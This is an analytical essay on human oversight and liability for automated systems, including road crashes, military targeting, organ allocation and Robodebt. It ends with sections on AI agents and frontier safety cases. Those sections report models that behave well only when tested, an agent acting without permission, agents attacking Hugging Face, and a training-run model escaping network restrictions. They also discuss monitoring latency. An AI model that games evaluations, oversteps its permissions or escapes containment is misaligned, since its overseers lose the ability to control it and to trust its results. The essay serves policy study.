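Supervisors can make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies, while algorithm aversion is rejecting its advice when there is good reason to follow it. Air defence provides deadly examples of both. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, mention two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile systems misidentified aircraft and three people died. The units had an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. On the cruiser Vincennes, by contrast, the crew rejected correct information from the ship's computer before shooting down the Iranian airliner, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

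Horowitz and Kahn studied both mistakes in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they believed came from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in training.

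People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. These figures are only indirect evidence of excessive trust, though, because they include changes that corrected a mistake.

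Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the original sample. The cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time and the civilians 11.6%. (The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14% and 23%, but also show the cadets switching less.) The cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the source was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in training, whereas the description made little difference to the civilians. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the civilians followed wrong advice from the AI in 9% of trials.

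Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets' better performance in practice may be a simpler explanation. They had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they had better reason to trust their own first answer. The two groups also took part three years apart.

Ten quick decisions cannot show what happens when someone watches a reliable machine for hours. In a 2020 study, the American insurers' institute IIHS followed 20 drivers for a month. Drivers whose cars helped with steering were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention at the end of the month as at the beginning. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite also found that people over-trust a machine more often when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

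A less attentive supervisor can cancel much of the benefit of better engineering. If a machine makes e dangerous errors per mile and its supervisor catches a share c of them, e(1 − c) errors per mile get through. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car makes one such error every 1,000 miles and an alert supervisor catches 90% of them, so one gets through every 10,000 miles. If engineers make the car ten times more reliable but the supervisor becomes bored and catches only 10%, one gets through about every 11,000 miles. The number of uncaught errors falls by only 10%, and each remaining crash looks like the supervisor's fault.

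Government offices have the same difficulty with software that helps to decide on benefits, bail or child protection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee such software. He concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The policies may even make things worse, because the promise of human review reassures the public and lets agencies adopt flawed software and avoid accountability for the harm it does. Green proposes that agencies first justify using the software at all, then produce evidence that their planned oversight works.

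His demand is reasonable, and it applies equally to cars and weapons. The evidence suggests that supervision can help, since the cadets usually kept their own answers and a remote operator can help a car that has already stopped. But supervisors need time, information and alertness, and a company or army can test whether its supervisors have them.

### The moral crumple zone and the Tempe crash

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to a technological system's failure, who takes the blame despite having had little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, this person protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Elish developed the idea from cases such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

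The death of Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by the Uber test car in Tempe in March 2018, is a good test of it. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, found that each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it then held back the brakes for one second, a delay built in to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

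The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looked up about a second before impact. Investigators found that she had spent much of the trip looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her lawyers later said that she was only listening to the show and had been checking work messages on another device. According to the Board, an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

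The Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one and seldom checked recordings from the driver-facing camera. Arizona had supervised the tests poorly. Yet a prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

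In the criminal courts, then, Vasquez, the nearest human, took all the blame. She doesn't fully match Elish's description, because she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, so it was fair to blame her for something. But it was unjust that the people who left one person to do such a monotonous job unchecked faced no comparable judgement, since research on automation would have led them to expect a lapse like hers.

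### The Florida verdict against Tesla

In a Florida case, a jury blamed both the driver and Tesla for a fatal crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so he had to watch the road throughout. While he was reaching for his dropped phone, the car went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. He testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

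The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to rely on it too heavily. Tesla answered that a distracted driver had caused the crash and that no car of the time would have prevented it. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

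The jurors held McGee mainly responsible but still ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, so if he was a moral crumple zone, he did not protect the company for long. The verdict suggests that ordinary people can recognize both a driver's carelessness and a design that encourages it. The two cases are hard to compare directly because a civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage, while a criminal court must decide whether each defendant is guilty. Elish's idea therefore seems to describe criminal prosecutions better than civil trials. The verdict against Tesla also came only after years of litigation by plaintiffs who refused to settle with the company.

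### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner, *Local Call*, reported on an Israeli system called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, and others said they mainly checked that the person was a man. The army reportedly knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

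The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently examine each target. Kahn and colleagues cite later press coverage in calling the initial reports of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". They say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that human commanders would accept. No court or public inquiry appears to have released records that would settle the matter.

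If the officers' figures are right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and about 3,700 of the people marked would not have been militants. Checking that each target was a man would have corrected few of those errors. Such a review would offer almost no protection, but it would let the army say that a person had approved every attack. Green found the same danger in government offices.

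According to the officers, commanders knew roughly how often the system was wrong and decided how carefully their staff would check it. Kahn and colleagues also attribute the important choice to commanders. On both accounts, there are people who could answer for the deaths, but no independent body can make them do so. The case is therefore not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. It doesn't fit the moral crumple zone either, because neither the reviewers nor anyone else appears to have taken the blame publicly.

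### Moving responsibility to a company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which holds cars to the standard of a careful and competent driver, addresses the crumple zone directly. If the government authorises a car as self-driving, a company designated as its "authorised self-driving entity" takes responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". She commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light while the system is driving, but she must still insure it and make sure everyone wears a seat belt. For journeys with nobody in charge, such as a taxi ride, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle. The government aims to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

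The company faces different sanctions from a driver. Regulators can fine it, order it to change the software, or withdraw its authorisation. It also commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies safety information, and the managers involved may too. The penalties are heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured. Criminal liability is sensible here because somebody is to blame for hiding test results that predicted a network's strange decision, even if nobody is to blame for the decision itself.

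The injured person does not have to wait for any of this, because an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the car's insurer to pay for injuries the car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim does not have to prove that a neural network was defective, which could take years and cost more than the claim is worth.

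Responsibility can still return to the person in the seat. The car may issue a transition demand, a warning that she must take over, and if she doesn't do so in time, she loses her immunity. The Act requires the warning to give her enough time and the car to be able to deal safely with her failure to respond. How well these conditions work depends on the research behind them. If regulators allowed ten seconds because most alert people managed it in a simulator, someone who had spent an hour watching a film, as the law allowed, could need longer and lose her immunity.

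Taxis with safety drivers are a harder case. Companies can test unauthorised self-driving cars on British roads with a safety driver on board, and the 2024 Act lets them carry passengers under a permit. The permit replaces ordinary taxi licensing but does not make the safety driver a user-in-charge, so she is still legally the driver, as Vasquez was. If she looked away and the taxi killed a cyclist, a court would compare her with a competent and careful driver, a test written for people who are steering. Parliament has not said how long a safety driver can be expected to keep watching a car that almost never requires her to intervene.

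The rules on compensation make the safety driver's position worse. The insurer's automatic duty to pay covers only authorised cars, not test vehicles, so the cyclist's family would have to show that someone was at fault. The easiest way would probably be to prove that the safety driver was careless, since her employer normally has to pay for her negligence. To get its money, the family would therefore have to build a case against the person with the least influence over the design. Parliament could avoid this by extending the insurer's duty to test vehicles. It could also make companies show that their shifts, cameras and alarms keep safety drivers alert.

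It is also less clear how the Act would treat an employee who sits behind the wheel of an authorised taxi during its first months, even though the taxi does not need her. She might count as a passenger until she touches the controls. If so, she would have a reason never to intervene, even if the company had put her there to reassure the public.

### What payment cannot replace

Holding companies liable achieves some of what people want from blame. Companies pay for victims' medical care and lost income, often more fully than a lone driver could, and the machine's designers have a financial reason to improve it. That reason is stronger when the payout is larger. The $243 million Florida verdict was about as large as most carmakers could expect in such a case, but it equalled only about a quarter of one per cent of Tesla's 2024 revenue. British regulators will be able to withdraw a company's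 authorisation, which is probably a greater threat.

Paying a family does not explain the death. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, on undisclosed terms and long before the investigators reported. If the case had ended with the settlement, nobody outside the company would have learned about the one-second delay. The British Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, so that engineers can speak more freely. The inspectors' reports would meet much of the need Sparrow described when he said grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why the person died.

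Some victims also want condemnation, but it would be wrong to punish whoever was closest just to satisfy them. Investigators can usually find real faults among people further removed from the harm. After the Cruise car dragged a woman in San Francisco, the company sent federal regulators a report that left out the dragging. In 2024 it admitted that the report was false and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Perhaps nobody deserved blame for the car pulling over, but people at Cruise could be blamed for the report because they decided what it said.

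All of this depends on courts, insurers and investigators that can compel a company to pay and disclose its records. A family in Gaza that believes a 20-second check led to a wrongful attack has no insurer to approach, and Israeli law generally exempts the state from civil liability for acts of war.

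## Whether rules made for cars fit drones and other machine decisions

Insurers, courts and crash investigators have some power over a company that runs driverless taxis. Armies, hospitals, welfare offices and software firms also let machines make decisions about people, but often no outsider has similar power over them. The public rules for handing decisions to machines are unusually detailed for cars, so lawmakers and engineers in other fields may want to copy them. Whether a rule works elsewhere depends on which features of roads it relies on.

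### Six elements and their assumptions

The rules for cars have six main elements, and the assumptions behind them hold fairly well in traffic:

- The human benchmark, a competent and careful driver, only makes sense if people already do the task and everyone wants fewer injuries. Traffic law also settles much of what "careful" means.
- Operating limits require engineers to describe the permitted conditions in advance. The car must be able to tell when it is leaving them, and stopping must usually be safe.
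- A safety case depends on finding most of the hazards beforehand, and on nobody changing them to defeat it.
- Crash reporting works because outcomes are visible and countable. A crash leaves a damaged car and often an injured person who knows what happened to her.
- A named responsible company is useful if a regulator can fine it or take away its authorisation.
- The ban on ranking people by personal features is possible because a car can do its job without comparing the people around it.

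These assumptions are only roughly true even on the road. Nearly everyone in traffic wants to get home unhurt, but driverless cars do have opponents. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

### Armed drones

Every injury on the road counts against the driver, whereas an army buys an attack drone to harm some people and spare others. There is also no agreed way to weigh harm to civilians against military advantage. In 2000 a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor in The Hague thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the two the same relative values. Researchers could test whether a drone recognises tanks better than soldiers do, but the lack of agreement means the human benchmark fails for the hardest part of the task, which is judging how many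 civilian deaths would be too many.

Operating limits are more useful. An army can confine a drone to one area, one hour and one class of target, and a drone that leaves those limits can usually hold fire. But the enemy will try to deceive it, and false satellite signals can make it miscalculate its position and attack outside the permitted area. The drone therefore needs a second check on its position, such as comparing the ground below with a stored map.

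Deception also weakens a safety case. Ukrainian officials told the *Washington Post* in 2022 that wooden copies of their rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. An enemy can also use real vehicles to deceive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone's software marks 95% of military lorries as targets and wrongly marks 2% of civilian ones.

| | Military lorries | Civilian lorries | Military marked | Civilian marked | Civilian share of those marked |
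|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 50 | 50 | 47.5 | 1.0 | 2% |
| Battlefield | 5 | 95 | 4.75 | 1.9 | 29% |

The software is equally accurate in both rows, but more than a quarter of the drone's targets are civilian once the enemy moves its lorries into civilian traffic. Real roads also differ from test tracks, but nobody creates that difference deliberately. An army could still write a useful safety case if the case covered one place for a short period and testers had tried to fool the drone as an enemy would. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its members to review whether new weapons are lawful, but not to publish the reviews.

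Incident reporting rules made for cars don't work for drones. Police, hospitals and insurers all record road crashes independently of the car company. After a drone attack, the army that ordered it often has the only log, and the people who could contradict that log may be dead or across the front line.

The remaining two elements need changes. A state and its commanders replace the named company, since the laws of war already make them answerable for unlawful attacks. But few victims have a court that can hold them to account. A drone can't treat everyone alike, because the law requires an army to distinguish fighters from civilians. A version of the German ban could forbid treating sex, age or ethnicity as proof that somebody is a fighter. It would have ruled out the check Israeli officers described for Lavender, which mainly consisted of confirming that the target was a man.

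### Sharing out livers

Carmakers can design a car to try to spare everybody, but doctors who allocate organs such as livers have to rank patients because there are not enough for everyone.

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, introduced a national formula in March 2018 for offering many donated livers. Previously, transplant centres had largely chosen among their own patients. The formula uses 21 facts about the patient, including age, and seven about the donor to estimate:

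benefit = expected survival with the liver − expected survival without it

Both estimates cover the next five years. The liver goes first to the patient with the highest score, whose doctors can still decline it.

Attia and colleagues summarised the results in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* in 2024. Short-term deaths on the waiting list fell, death rates became more equal across age groups, and livers shifted from younger patients to older ones. A consultant had told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and three colleagues attributed much of the problem to the five-year limit. These invented figures, in years of life, show how it works:

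| | Without, over 5 years | With, over 5 years | Benefit | Without, over 20 years | With, over 20 years | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 28 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| Patient aged 62 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

The older patient gains more over five years, but the younger one gains more over 20. There are good reasons to use the shorter period, since forecasts over 20 years are much less reliable and the older patient will probably die sooner without help. But the choice of period is easy to mistake for a technical detail, when it favours one group over another.

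Applied literally, the German ban would outlaw this formula, because age can affect the ranking. A narrower rule would let doctors use a personal feature only if it predicts need or benefit and they have justified it in public. Prediction alone isn't enough. Many American hospitals estimated kidney function with an equation that raised the result for Black patients by about 16%, because this had fitted the averages in earlier research. Patients could start to build up waiting time for a transplant once the figure fell to 20. The adjustment could raise a Black patient's score from 18 to 20.9, so that she had to get sicker before she qualified. The national transplant network banned the adjustment in 2022 and later ordered hospitals to give back the lost time. By March 2024 more than 14,000 Black patients had received extra waiting time, about two years on average, according to the Associated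 Press.

The requirements for operating limits and reporting apply to organ allocation unchanged. The British scheme has clear limits, with separate routes for children and for the most urgent cases. Reporting is, if anything, better than for cars, because a national registry records patients, transplants and deaths, and researchers have used such records to study the effect of age.

The other rules need changes to fit liver allocation. Analysts can compare outcomes before and after 2018, but whether the formula is better than the old system depends on whether people care most about deaths on the list, years of life or equal chances. A safety case would need evidence for each age group and protection against cheating. In 2012 German investigators found that doctors at several transplant centres had supplied false data, including records of dialysis that never took place, to move patients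 up the waiting list. NHS Blood and Transplant can answer for its formula, but some patients will always go without a liver, and it can't reasonably compensate them all.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 Australia's government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments. Software took the income a person's employers had reported to the tax office for the year, divided it by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight. If that figure was higher than the income the person had declared while on benefits, the government could demand money back.

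Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits. She truthfully declares no income for the second half. The software averages her earnings over the whole year, at A$500 a fortnight, so it looks as if she has hidden A$6,500. She has to find old payslips to prove she hasn't. Officials used to do more of this checking themselves, often by contacting the employer.

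The government pursued more than 400,000 people on this basis. In November 2019 it conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful, and in 2021 a judge approved a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion, most of it in refunds and cancelled debts. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Operating limits carry over from cars without changes, and they would have prevented much of the harm. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, so the agency could have used it for them and referred everyone else to an official. A safety case would have to include the claim that the basic method is lawful, which is seldom an issue with cars. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, and an independent assessor who saw that advice would have had grounds to stop the scheme.

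A rule like crash reporting would not catch false debts issued by software, because a false debt looks like a real one in the agency's records until someone contests it, and many people paid without doing so. Officials would instead have to recheck a random sample by hand, which would also let them compare the software fairly with human caseworkers. That comparison is harder in courts. If a judge jails a defendant because software rates him as dangerous, nobody can find out what he would have done if released.

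When a welfare agency lets a machine make decisions, the agency is clearly responsible for them, but a regulator can't withdraw its licence as it can a carmaker's, and taxpayers fund any compensation. The ban on using personal features in decisions also needs exceptions, since eligibility for a pension depends on age.

The car rules give people no right to reasons or to an appeal. Someone who receives a debt notice needs to know how the agency calculated the debt and must be able to challenge it before paying. Robodebt's victims did have a right of appeal, and from 2017 members of the tribunal that heard welfare cases ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. The government accepted those rulings one at a time, never appealed them to a higher level where the decisions would have become public, and kept using the method on everyone else. When engineers find a dangerous fault in one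 car, the carmaker recalls every car that has it. Welfare agencies should likewise respond to a successful appeal against a formula by suspending the formula and reopening every case it decided.

### A general-purpose AI agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools they need, from general-purpose agents such as Claude Code, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet.

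A company can write a short list of operating limits for an agent that works in one domain. An airline's refund agent, for example, might be allowed to see one customer's bookings and refund up to £200. No such list exists for a general-purpose agent. Restricting its tools does little, because with just a browser it can look up a train or apply for a loan. Engineers can describe driving conditions by speed limit and weather, but they have no comparable way to describe everything a user might ask for.

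A car can also check its position against a map, but an agent has no instrument to measure whether it has gone beyond what its user meant. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly for this reason. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Operating limits, at least in the form that cars use, therefore fail for a general-purpose agent.

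Researchers can compare an agent with a competent employee on only one kind of task at a time, and the results may mislead. David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, has warned that the latest models may recognise a test and behave well for its duration, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. A carmaker can tune a car to pass a known test, but the car does not work out for itself that it is being tested. If Robinson is right, researchers cannot assume that nobody is manipulating the results, because the model itself may be doing so.

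A California law already requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under that law and the EU's AI Act. But an agent's mistakes can be harder to notice than a car crash, and a user may never learn that it deleted the wrong file. It is also harder to name a responsible company, because one firm may train the model, another may connect it to a payment system, and the user may give it a careless instruction. Whether the agent may consider personal characteristics depends on the task. It should ignore age when it sorts job applications, but it needs to know a child's age to buy the right train ticket.

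| Element | Armed drone | Organ allocation | Welfare or court decision | General-purpose AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | Fails | With changes | With changes | With changes |
| Operating limits | With changes | Carries over | Carries over | Fails |
| Safety case | With changes | With changes | With changes | With changes |
| Incident reporting | Fails | Carries over | Fails | With changes |
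| Named responsible body | With changes | With changes | With changes | With changes |
| Ban on ranking by personal features | With changes | Fails | With changes | With changes |

Only three of the 24 combinations carry over unchanged. The safety case and the named responsible body never fail outright, because neither contains a moral standard of its own. The safety case organises an argument, and the named body has to answer for it. Copying them therefore does not settle what a good decision would be.

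### Driving levels for software

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted the SAE's numbered driving levels into a scale of autonomy for AI agents, starting with a system that can act only as a person dictates. They treated autonomy as one of four dimensions, along with efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and used all four to compare a Waymo car with AlphaGo and two language models. A single scale is adequate for cars because they all do the same job, but it is much less informative about agents, since two equally autonomous agents may differ enormously in what they can do.

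Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a similar scheme in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, though they do not cite the driving levels. They define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels describe the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show that developers can choose the level, they imagine giving one agent the same research request at each of them. For an operator, the agent suggests search terms while she plans the work. For an approver, it does nearly everything and stops only for things like a password or her consent to a consequential step. An observer can read the log or press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise intervene.

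Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, and would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment. This process is closer to how cars are authorised than the levels are.

However, the test that Feng and colleagues propose partly measures competence, which they wanted to keep separate from autonomy. Assessors would first run the agent alone, then add more and more human help until it passed a set score, and assign a level according to how much help it had needed. An agent that never consults anyone but fails half its tasks would be rated below the top level, although it is more dangerous than one that works alone and succeeds.

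Zheng, Dong and colleagues, most of them from ExxonMobil's technology company, make a related criticism of the driving analogy. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), they argue that such scales often merge what a system can do with what it may do. An employee may be able to sign a contract and still need a manager's approval. The group therefore assesses an agent's capability first, which sets the highest level it could be permitted, and then chooses a permitted level based on the risk, who is accountable and whether the agent's actions are reversible. Engineers can undo a change to stored code, for example, but not a command that has already altered a chemical process. Zheng and colleagues also point out that Feng's levels include no method for weighing consequences, so an agent that books restaurants and one that moves a company's money could both have the user as approver.

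The criticism applies more to schemes that copy the levels of car automation than to the car levels themselves. A British regulator decides whether to authorise a self-driving car, whatever level its maker claims. People who borrow only the level numbers for other machines leave out this regulatory decision.

*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) defends borrowing the driving levels because of how they treat failure. Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether a person must be available to take over when something goes wrong, not in driving skill. This is probably the most useful idea to copy, because it makes a company decide in advance who will deal with failures. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts it to office software by replacing the car's stop in a safe place with a return to an earlier stable state. That works for a database but not for an email that a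 customer has already read.

The numbers themselves have lost their shared meaning, as their use of "level 3" shows:

| Scheme | What happens at level 3 |
|---|---|
| SAE, for cars | The system drives within its limits, and a person must take over on request |
| Feng and colleagues | The agent plans and does most of the work, and consults the user |
| Zheng and colleagues | The agent acts under supervision, with approval, a way to undo its actions or measures to limit the harm |
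| *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* | The system handles low- and moderate-risk actions without continuous supervision, and refers cases outside its domain to people |

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another scheme, in which "level 3" means that the person and the AI collaborate as equals. A buyer who knows only that an agent is "level 3" therefore doesn't know whether anyone has to watch it.

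Companies have reasons to use the levels anyway. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng's version to sort a firm's own agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. This suggests that the levels are convenient. Showing that they prevent harm would require comparing incidents at companies that use them with incidents at similar companies that don't.

### Safety cases before training

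*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to release. OpenAI has since applied the idea earlier, to training. In July 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. On 20 September, a model in training got past the company's network restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

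Eight days after the escape, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company compared its plans with aviation and nuclear power rather than cars. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each increase in capability brings new complexity.

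The proposal includes some good safeguards. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), someone outside the training team must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, which the team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alarm in time. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its investigators' findings.

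Specialists have doubts about how AI developers use the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who study safety assurance at the University of York, criticise how AI alignment researchers have borrowed safety cases from older industries. Robinson, the former OpenAI employee, thinks the leading AI companies lack the layers of redundancy that protect a nuclear plant. The blogger thezvi wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought fully carrying it out would put OpenAI far ahead of present practice.

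A safety case for training is also harder to write than one for a car, because engineers can test the car they intend to sell, while a training run produces a system that nobody has seen before. Even finished models can surprise their makers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways while staff were using it. The company's earlier tests had missed these failures, and OpenAI suspended access while it wrote new tests.

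The argument therefore has to rest mainly on containment and monitoring, so that even a badly behaved model cannot do much damage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) takes this approach. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models look for ways out. These claims are easier to test than claims about a future model's character, but the September escape shows that they can be wrong too.

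Monitoring also has to be fast enough. In August OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and expected staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within another 30. By November it could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but on those figures a dangerous agent might run for an hour before anyone gave the order. A car's safety systems have to react in a fraction of a second, but they only have to recognise an imminent collision. OpenAI's staff may have to interpret a long series of actions that are each harmless on their own.

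OpenAI said in its November post that it had introduced safety cases and that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back, but news of that decision came out the day OpenAI published the proposal, so the new process is very unlikely to have caused it.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with the independent assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine claims such as the claim that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger complains that the assessors have less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief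 executive, promised in September, when he pledged to match a plan to give evaluators the same access as employees.

The assessors can publish criticism, but OpenAI's senior leaders decide whether to veto a run, and they have a commercial interest in finishing it. Under the British Act, by contrast, carmakers have to convince a regulator before the law treats their cars as self-driving.
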